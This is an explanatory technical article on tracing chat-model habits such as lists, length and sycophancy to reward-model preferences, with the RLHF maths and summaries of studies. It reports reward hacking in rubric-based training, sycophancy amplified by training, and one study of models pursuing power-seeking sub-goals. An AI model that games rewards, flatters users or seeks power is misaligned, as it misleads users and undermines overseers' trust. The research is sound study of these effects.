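# Tracing a Chat Model's Personality Traits to What Its Reward Model Prefers

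## How training on preferences shapes the way a chat model talks

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to give long answers broken into bulleted lists, often open by praising the question, and refuse requests in stock phrases. Some of these habits come from the reward model, a second model used in training that gives each reply a single score for quality. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model scores replies with lists slightly above equally good replies without them, the assistant ends up writing more lists, even if nobody at the laboratory intended it. Tracing a trait to the reward model means showing that the trait came from these scores and not from something else.

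A trait here is a countable feature of a model's manner, measured as a rate, such as the share of replies that contain a list or the number of apologies per thousand words. "Warmth" becomes a trait only once someone has decided what to count. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 18 models on 25 measures, including the use of lists, headers and stock openings and closings. The average distance in header use between two replies to the same prompt was 0.080 when one model wrote both and 0.404 when two different models did. Habits of this kind are therefore specific to particular models, and something in each model's history must explain them. A rate also needs a baseline. *Not X, but When* (2026), which studies a Mandarin writing tic, reports 0.942 uses per 10,000 characters in human text and between 2.38 and 8.68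 in commercial models.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. After pretraining, a base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It may continue with an answer or with a second question, as on a forum page.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the laboratory trains this model to imitate example replies written by people or generated by existing models. The model now answers the wine question, but it also picks up the style of the examples. If most of the household advice in them came as numbered steps, the wine answer probably will too. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, the starting point that later training should not move too far from.

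The laboratory next collects preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to the wine question. Reply A gives four bulleted steps, and reply B gives the same advice in a paragraph. A rater, either a person or another language model, marks one as better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that laboratories use these pairs as a proxy for human preferences because nobody can write those preferences down as a formula to optimise. The laboratory then trains the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs one number, on many thousands of such pairs.

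During reinforcement learning, the chat model, called the policy at this stage, writes new replies to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the others less likely. When the model is in use, the operator places a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's question. It may ask for short answers or a playful tone, and it changes how the model replies without changing the model itself.

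The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation as the standard sequence, and adds that production systems usually repeat it. Laboratories keep revising the preference data and the reward models, so a trait present at the start of one round may come from the reward used in an earlier one.

### From comparisons to scores

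The step from "A is better than B" to a number rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score the reward model gives a reply. If it gives the bulleted reply 1.8 and the paragraph 1.0, the difference is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the model predicts that raters would choose the bulleted reply 69 times in 100. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.37 if the rater chose the bulleted reply and 1.17 if the rater chose the paragraph. In the second case, the next update moves the two scores closer together.

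Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Scores of 101.8 and 101.0 would give the same 69 per cent, and nothing in training fixes the scores' overall level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows in two lemmas that reward functions imply the same preferences between replies, and lead to the same best policy, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

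A score of 1.8 on the wine question cannot be compared with a score of −3.0 on a tax question, so testing whether lists earn more reward requires comparing replies to the same prompt, as training does. If lists happen to be common on prompts where every reply scores high, replies with lists will have a higher average score across prompts even if lists earn nothing. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese model of that name, describes a within-prompt comparison for reasoning tasks, which involved drawing 32 replies to each prompt, subtracting their mean reward from each score and dividing the result by their standard deviation.

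### From scores to a changed policy

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually has this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, the reply is y, π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The objective has an exact solution:

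π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The best policy is thus a reweighted version of the reference model. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out, so this is the second lemma again.

If every reply with a list scores exactly 0.8 more than every reply without one, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.8/β).

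| β | Factor on the odds | Share of lists, starting from 30% | Share of lists, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 49% | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 7.4 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 2,981 | 99.9% | 97% |

The same difference in score can leave a trait rare or make it nearly universal, depending on β and how often the reference model already showed the trait. A trait that the reference model never shows will stay absent, however highly it would score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a case of this with a search agent. Before any SFT, the agent's queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check, and the reward stayed flat until the model could produce output that could be graded.

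Real training stops short of the optimum, and some recent recipes have no KL term. The GLM-5 team removed it for reasoning tasks, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without it for the open Olmo 3 models. When β is zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring replies, and how close training gets to that policy depends on the number of steps and the limits on each update. In that case, the table gives the direction of the change but not its size.

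### Best-of-N and direct preference optimization

Best-of-N applies a reward model without reinforcement learning. The laboratory draws N replies from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Under the same assumption about lists, and with a starting share of 30 per cent, the winner contains a list unless all N replies lack one. The share among winners is therefore 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76 per cent for N = 4 and 99.7 per cent for N = 16. This selection does not change the model, but if the laboratory then fine-tunes a model on the winners, a procedure called rejection sampling, that model learns the trait from what looks like ordinary SFT data. The GLM-5 team used rejection sampling to improve its examples for coding and agent tasks.

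Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by taking the equation for the best policy and solving for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two replies' rewards, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula uses. DPO therefore adjusts the policy to make β log(π/π_ref), an implicit reward, higher for the chosen reply than for the rejected one. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the bulleted wine reply by 2 and lowered that of the paragraph by 6, the list's implicit reward is 0.8 higher than the paragraph's, as in the earlier example. Anyone with the models from before and after DPO can compute this difference for any pair of replies, so a DPO-trained model can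 still be tested without a separate reward model.

DPO ordinarily trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning scores what the policy writes as it trains. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives this difference as the reason for choosing reinforcement learning.

### Several reward signals at once

In current practice, a reward model is often one of several reward signals used to train a chat model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on signals "from a variety of sources", covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written specification and whether users like the answer. According to that account, the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting behaviour. The GLM-5 team combined three kinds of signal for general chat: fixed rules, trained reward models,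 and language models that write an evaluation before giving a grade. Its report describes the trained reward models as efficient but the easiest to exploit through superficial patterns.

Judge models that follow written criteria, or rubrics, now do some of the scoring that reward models used to do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks with no checkable answer. The policy itself grades replies against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but notes that the documentation is often partial. Some laboratories also write criteria for a model's character.

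Rewards based on written criteria can favor replies that include more. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) set the reward to the share of rubric items that a research plan satisfied. Longer plans naturally satisfy more items, so the researchers subtracted a full point from any plan over 750 words. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who had the rubric preferred one policy to its predecessor, while judges without the rubric preferred the predecessor. The gains were mostly on criteria that a reply meets by including something, such as completeness.

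When a laboratory combines several reward signals, the policy is trained on their weighted sum. If a reward model favours lists by 0.8, but its score is weighted by one half and a formatting rule subtracts 0.4, the policy gets no net reward for writing more lists. The Rufus-Air recipe pairs a public reward model with a penalty that grows with length, so that reward model's preference for long answers may not appear in full in the finished assistant. A trait can also grow while the reward model stays the same, if other signals change. OpenAI believes that changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

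The last stage of training may not use a reward. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own rewards, and then trained the final model to match their output probabilities, a method called distillation. The final model can therefore pick up a way of talking that one specialist learned from its rewards.

### Where a trait can enter

A trait in a finished assistant can come from the pretraining text, the SFT examples, the raters' tastes, an error in the reward model or the system prompt. More than one of these can contribute to the same trait.

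Pretraining text sets the rates that later training starts from, but it does not seem to account for the Mandarin tic. *Not X, but When* also covers twelve smaller open models at various stages (base, SFT and DPO). Ten of them used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, which is below the human rate. Commercial models differ from these in size and data as well as in later training, so the comparison can't show which training stage is responsible.

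SFT examples are the best-documented alternative to the reward as a source of a chat model's traits. Qiu and colleagues followed two open training pipelines and found that the conventions peculiar to a model emerged during SFT, and that preference training then selectively changed some of them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied odd habits such as contradicting users who are right. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, they traced such habits to accidental correlations in the SFT examples. The habits survived the DPO and reinforcement learning that followed.

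The effect of preference training seems to depend on how much the paired replies differ. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of the opinions that models express, found that widely used preference datasets barely changed the opinions established in SFT, because the chosen and rejected replies expressed such similar opinions. When the researchers built pairs that differed widely, preference training overrode the SFT stage. The same should hold for manner. If both replies to the wine question contain bullets, the rater's choice gives no information about bullets. Which stage has more influence also varies between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how far each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when OLMo-2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut the range by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the figures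 were 14.9 and 25.6 per cent.

Rater taste and reward model error both shape the assistant's replies through the reward score, and they are easy to confuse. When raters choose the bulleted reply and the reward model favours bullets, it has learned their taste correctly. *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course on the subject, points out that raters' preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have several dimensions that training reduces to one number. When the rater is a language model, its biases replace human ones. Reward model error occurs when the reward model favours something raters did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that formatting or an authoritative tone often accompanied the replies raters approved, and that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual replies that the preference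 data hardly covered, where these surface features dominate the score.

The system prompt is the easiest source of a trait to overlook from outside, because users normally do not see it. It can suppress a trait as well as produce one. To correct the April 2025 update, OpenAI changed the system prompt before it restored the earlier model. A year later, Willison (2026) published a line from the instructions for the company's coding assistant, beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". If that product rarely mentioned goblins, this would be weak evidence about what the underlying model had learned from the reward.

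## What must be shown before a trait is put down to the reward

Because a trait can have several sources, putting it down to the reward takes four checks, each of which rules out different rivals.

| Check | What it has to show | What it rules out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | The trait became more common during reinforcement learning | Pretraining text, SFT examples, the system prompt | Checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning |
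| Rewrite | The reward is higher with the trait than without it, all else equal | A trait that merely accompanies something the reward favours | The reward itself |
| Size | The rise is about as large as the reward gap predicts | Side effects of the training algorithm, preferences too weak to matter | The reward, and replies from the earlier checkpoint |
| Retraining | Changing the reward changes the trait | Changes that any reward would have produced | The reward, and the means to train again |

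### A rise during reinforcement learning

The rate check compares how often a trait appears in the model just before reinforcement learning and in the model after it, using the same prompts and sampling settings and no system prompt. If the earlier model already used lists as often as the later one, the habit came from an earlier stage of training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, is known for interrupting its own working with remarks such as "wait" and "Aha". In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Zero's base model 500 mathematics problems and found that it already made such remarks. R1-Zero made them more often, so reinforcement learning had amplified an existing habit. Murray and colleagues followed the odd habits that Tülu 3 had picked up in SFT through its later checkpoints. Some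 grew and others shrank, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting which.

The result can depend on which checkpoints are compared. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracked how often OLMo-3, at different stages of training, pursued sub-goals that would help with almost any goal, such as gaining power. The model did this on 25 per cent of 76 test tasks after SFT, 38 per cent after DPO and 46 per cent at step 200 of reinforcement learning, but on only 12 per cent at the end. Stopping at step 200 would therefore have shown a rise, although the final model showed a fall. Small test sets also add noise. Between SFT and DPO, the behaviour appeared on 18 new tasks and disappeared from 8. If the underlying tendency had not changed, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

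Even a clear rise in a trait during reinforcement learning may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, relies on the within-prompt comparison described earlier for GLM-5. In its original form, it also divides each reply's contribution by the reply's length, so each word of a 1,000-word wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each word of a 100-word one does. Liu and colleagues showed that this makes wrong answers grow longer, although the reward depends only on correctness. Their corrected version stopped the growth without changing the reward.

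Rewards that carry no information can change a model too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training with random rewards, starting from twelve checkpoints taken midway through a model's development. The average effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about the cause. One explanation is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a probability. The limit is a ratio, so likely replies can gain more probability than rare ones. Other researchers attribute the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards do not reliably help. These experiments measured accuracy rather than personality, but a habit that was already common could become more common in the same way.

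### How the reward changes a trait's rate

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a formula for the change in a trait's rate when training reaches the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Their β stands for the strength of optimisation and is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their exp(βr) becomes exp(r/β) here:

change in rate = Cov_ref(t(x, y), exp(r(x, y)/β)) / Z(x)

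The function t is 1 if the reply has the trait and 0 otherwise. The covariance is taken over the reference model's replies to one prompt, and it is positive if replies with the trait tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). As before, Z(x) is the normalising number, the average of exp(r/β) over those replies.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so the trait's new rate is the reference model's average of t · exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). The old rate is the reference model's average of t. Since Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the old rate from the new one gives the covariance of t and exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by Z(x).

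For a trait that is either present or absent, the formula becomes:

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the trait's starting rate, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among replies with the trait, and m₀ is the average among replies without it. Training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the replies have the trait and zero when all or none do.

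If the trait adds a constant d to the reward, m₁/m₀ is exp(d/β), the factor on the odds in the earlier table. With d/β = 1 the factor is 2.72, which raises a trait from 20 per cent to about 40 per cent, but from 1 per cent only to about 2.7 per cent. A small rise therefore does not prove that the preference is weak, because the rise also depends on how common the trait was at the start.

Real scores vary from reply to reply, so the reward gap is the average score of replies with the trait minus the average score of replies without it. Shapira and colleagues show that when β is large, and the reward therefore exerts little pressure, the sign of this gap gives the direction of the trait's change. Under stronger pressure, a few very high scores can reverse that direction. Suppose every reply with the trait scores 1, while replies without it score 0 in 95 cases out of 100 and 3 in the other five.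 The average score is then 1 with the trait and 0.15 without it. With β = 1, a trait that starts in 50 per cent of replies rises to 58 per cent. With β = 0.5 it falls to 26 per cent, because the rare replies scoring 3 now dominate m₀, the average of exp(r/β) over replies without the trait. Predicting the effect of strong training therefore requires the averages of exp(r/β), not just the average scores.

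The version for best-of-N is:

change in rate = N · Cov_ref(t(x, y), U(y)^(N−1))

U(y) is the share of the reference model's replies that score no higher than y. The selection depends only on how replies rank, and a larger N shifts more probability to the top-ranked ones. With N = 16, a reply gains probability only if it ranks in roughly the top 17 per cent. The proof assumes that no two replies tie for the highest score, which is reasonable for a reward model with finely graded scores but not for a reward with only two values, right and wrong.

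### Traits the reward prefers and traits that rise alongside them

The covariance between the reward and a trait can be positive even when the reward does not depend on the trait. Suppose a reward gives d points for a correct answer and none otherwise. Half of the reference model's replies are correct, and lists appear in 60 per cent of the correct replies and 20 per cent of the incorrect ones. With d/β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.72, so the share of correct replies rises from 50 to 73 per cent. Lists remain as common as before within each group, but their overall rate rises from 40 per cent to about 49 per cent (0.73 × 60 + 0.27 × 20).

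Training on this reward made lists nine percentage points more common, even though the reward does not depend on whether a reply contains a list. Replies with lists still score higher on average, because three quarters of them are correct, compared with a third of replies without lists. The reward gap is therefore 0.42d, where d is the difference in score between a correct and an incorrect reply.

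A paired rewrite test would find no preference for lists here. The test scores two versions of the same reply that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the trait. Rewriting a paragraph as a list leaves the score unchanged, at d if the reply is correct and at zero if it is incorrect. The reward gap is positive because it compares different replies, and those with lists are more often correct. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models with rewrites, is designed to separate a trait's causal effect on the score from its correlation with the score.

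"The reward raised it" and "the reward prefers it" are therefore different claims. The first depends on the starting model as well as the reward. If the reference model had used lists in 40 per cent of both correct and incorrect replies, the same reward would have left them at 40 per cent. The second concerns only the scores, and it can be true even if lists become no more common, for example if lists score slightly higher but the model mostly uses them in wrong answers. The possible rise also differs. In the original example, lists can never exceed 60 per cent, their rate among correct replies, however small β becomes, whereas a direct bonus for lists would push them towards 100 per cent.

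Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, produced this effect with sycophancy. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included someone's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for choosing correctly. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. It had learned to agree because agreement usually went with being correct. When only 10 or 25 per cent were right, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the trained model. The example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess.

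The researchers tracked the change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait of the text itself, the equation states that the change in the trait's average level over one training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step changed each reply's probability. Their estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy. But the equation holds for any update, including one distorted by GRPO's division by length, so a close match does not show that the reward was responsible. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate suggestions is better evidence.

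Soubki and colleagues cite two cases from biology that illustrate the difference between a trait that is selected for and one that comes along with it. In a 1982 study, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds, and these males mated more successfully. The experiment changed only the tail, just as a paired rewrite changes only one trait, so it showed a preference for long tails. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations many had floppy ears and spotted coats, which he had not selected for.

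How a developer can correct a trait depends on whether the reward model prefers the trait itself. If the reward model prefers lists, the developer can retrain the reward model. If lists become more common only because they accompany correct answers, the reward model has no such preference to remove. The developer could instead add a penalty for lists, or add SFT examples in which correct answers come without them.

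### Whether the rise matches the prediction

The size check tests whether the reward gap is large enough to explain the rise in the trait. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested predictions of such changes on a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model. They edited a reward model to raise or lower the value of headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training, they drew 16 replies to each of 200 prompts and predicted the effect of every edit in two ways. One prediction used the covariance between a feature and the change in score across the model's own replies. The other used the drop in score when they deleted only that feature from a reply, which is a form of paired rewrite test.

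Both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose predicted direction was consistent across starting models. The covariance explained 82 per cent of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, and the deletion method explained 50 per cent. For length alone, the covariance explained 84 per cent and the deletion method 7 per cent. The researchers think the methods differed so much on length because longer replies also received higher rewards when the edited reward model favoured headers, so length rose alongside a preferred trait.

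Anyone running the size check should therefore make both predictions. The covariance shows how much of the rise could come from selection by the reward, and the rewrite test shows how much of that comes from a preference for the trait itself. In the list example, the covariance predicts a rise of nine points and the rewrite test predicts none.

The match will rarely be exact, since training usually stops short of the optimum. With the KL coefficient that Wang and colleagues used, the theory predicted a response of 200 units for each unit of covariance, but they measured between 41 and 49 after 200 steps. Where an edit lowered the value of headers, however, headers fell two to three times as far as predicted. A rise within a factor of two or three of the prediction therefore reasonably supports the reward as the source. A large rise where the covariance is near zero suggests that the source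 is the algorithm or another reward signal.

It helps to estimate the speed of training from a different run instead of relying on 1/β. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, gives an equation for this under GRPO:

change in log-odds per step ≈ 2c · a · p(1 − p)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, p is the trait's current rate, and a is how far replies with the trait score above the others, in standard deviations within a prompt. The constant c describes the training recipe, and the company fitted it on one completed run. At the start, a trait at 1 per cent moves about 16 times more slowly than one at 20 per cent with the same a, so a short run can leave a rare trait almost unchanged even if replies with it score clearly higher.

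A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the usual estimate, which is based on the best of several attempts before training. These correlations are for predictions of reward, not of the model's manner. Reflection AI also reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a given reward would increase or suppress unwanted behaviours, and that the company used such predictions to reduce unnecessary formatting.

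### Changing the reward

The retraining check gives the most direct evidence of cause, but it needs a control. *PoEM* (2026), which presents a method for predicting the result of training on a new reward, found that a few changes learned under some rewards predict much of what a model learns under others, possibly because reinforcement learning moves a model in certain directions whatever the reward. If a model writes more lists after a developer switches reward models, the increase might have been just as large under the old one.

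Wang and colleagues made a placebo by retraining the original reward model on the same preference pairs as the edited models, but with labels that reproduced its own earlier scores. From each starting point, they used the same random seed and prompt order for the placebo run and the edited runs, so they could attribute any difference in headers between them to the edit.

Subtracting points for lists does not show why the model learned to use them, because the penalty would reduce lists whether the reward had preferred them or they had merely accompanied correct answers. A better test is to remove the preference from the reward, confirm with paired rewrites that it is gone, and train again from the same checkpoint. If lists still increase as much as before, the preference did not cause the increase.

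### What can be checked from outside

Outsiders cannot complete any of the four checks on a closed model. They can count how often a trait appears in successive releases, but a new release may differ from the last in its pretraining data, SFT examples and reward all at once. They can also use the developer interface to see whether the trait persists without the consumer product's system prompt, which can rule out that prompt as the only source. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists human feedback, the choice of algorithm and the sampling settings among the possible reasons for the model's overuse of certain words, but could investigate them only indirectly. Outsiders can also run paired rewrites through a public reward model, but this shows what that reward model prefers, and the closed model's developer may have used a very different one.

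Open weights let researchers compare a model before and after it is trained as an assistant. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with Llama. Of 32 words that earlier research had found language models overuse, 28 were more common in the assistant version, and in an experiment human evaluators favoured such words. Human feedback is therefore a plausible source, but this does not complete the rate check, because the assistant version also went through SFT, and the evaluators' choices are only indirect evidence of what the reward model scored highly.

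An outsider can run the rate check when developers publish a checkpoint from each stage, as they have for Tülu 3 and OLMo-3. For a model trained with DPO, an outsider can also score paired rewrites with the implicit reward, but the size check would be circular because that reward is calculated from the change it is supposed to predict. An outsider can avoid this circularity with a published reward model and the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. Retraining is affordable mainly on small models, such as those used by Wang and Soubki and their colleagues, and the results apply to a large closed model only by analogy.

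## Testing what a reward model prefers

Suppose an assistant writes too many lists, and an investigator suspects that the reward model favours them. The paired rewrite test can check this using only the reward model's scores.

### The paired rewrite test

1. Define the trait so that any reply either has it or lacks it. Collect replies of both kinds, preferably the policy's own, on the prompts where the habit shows up.
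2. Ask a language model to reverse the trait in each reply and change nothing else. Read a sample of the results, and revise the instruction until the rewrites do this.
3. Ask the same model to reverse the trait again. Every reply now has one rewritten version with the trait and one without.
4. Score both rewritten versions as answers to the original prompt, and subtract the score without the trait from the score with it.
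5. Average the differences and compute a confidence interval. Do this separately for replies that began with the trait and replies that began without it, because the two averages can differ.

The second rewrite in step 3 is the main idea of *RATE*. Language models tidy text as they rewrite it. GPT-4o, which the researchers used, corrected typing errors nearly every time, whatever trait it was changing. A comparison between an original and its rewrite therefore measures the trait and the tidying together. Comparing two rewritten versions cancels the tidying, because both have been through it. For a reply y that has the trait:

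difference = r(x, y″) − r(x, y′)

Here y′ is y rewritten to lack the trait, and y″ is y′ rewritten to have it again. For a reply that starts without the trait, the order of subtraction is reversed. The calculation does not use the original reply's score.

To show the effect of a single rewrite, the researchers chose a trait that should not matter to any reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30 per cent of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

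| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

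The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score does not depend on whether the trait is present. The first assumption could easily fail for lists. If a model drops linking sentences when it turns prose into a list and adds them when it turns a list into prose, the list version will always be shorter, and the second rewrite will not cancel the difference. An investigator should therefore compare the two sets of rewrites on length and other countable features before trusting the result.

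The correction also matters for real reward models. On several leading public models, simple averages gave much larger effects than double rewrites for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Five suspected preferences

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to test five features that people often complain about in chat models: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They call a reply vague if it makes many general statements instead of a few specific ones.

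The researchers used 100 prompts for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they used real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For sycophancy, they generated prompts that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used technical questions about language processing, 78 written by people and 22 generated. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the replies.

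The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork. The three judge models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also compared the two versions in each pair, and their majority vote became the human label. Crowdworkers labelled the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves.

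The study reports two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree

A reward model and the raters can have the same overall skew toward flattery and still disagree on individual pairs. For example, each might choose the flattering version in half the pairs, but in different pairs.

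The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, the highest skew of the five features, but human raters chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15 per cent. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They preferred the vaguer version in about 61 per cent of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them in about 40 per cent of pairs. The judge models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' miscalibration was 39.4 per cent.

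Jargon shows why miscalibration is the wrong measure for tracing a trait. The reward models disagreed with people in more than half the jargon pairs, because people chose the jargon version only 20.9 per cent of the time. The models scored it higher in 47.5 per cent of pairs. They favour jargon more often than people do, but that does not mean they would push a policy towards it. Skew, the share of pairs a feature wins, is a better measure for tracing, but it ignores the size of the wins and losses. A feature that wins 60 pairs by 0.1 points and loses 40 by a full point has a skew of 60 per cent but lowers the average score. Checking the size of the preference requires the average score difference.

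In the vagueness example the researchers print, the specific version is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points, so the reward model's apparent preference for vagueness may partly be a preference for structure. The printed instruction for removing structure is also word for word the one for removing agreeable language. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure. Anyone reusing the prompts would need to correct the instruction.

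The researchers also looked for the features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two replies was a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. The researchers suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data.

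To test a remedy, the researchers took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected reply, and kept that reply labelled as rejected. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. For structure and jargon, these included some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

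| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so penalising these features either had no effect or moved the models away from human choices. With only 100 pairs, the intervals are wide, and a preference that changes the choice in one pair out of ten would be hard to detect.

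### Preferences nobody suspected

A paired rewrite can only test a trait that someone has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built a search that generates candidate traits itself. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, the top-ranked reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time.

The search runs separately on 20 topics, such as how-to guides and opinions on politicians, because a reward model may favour something on one topic and not on another. Language models write the user prompts for each topic, and six open chat models answer them. A language model then reads several replies to the same prompt, ordered by score, and proposes features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers did not mention reward models in its instructions, so that it would not just list known biases. They also reversed the scores, so that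 the high-scoring replies appeared to have scored badly and the model looked for faults in them.

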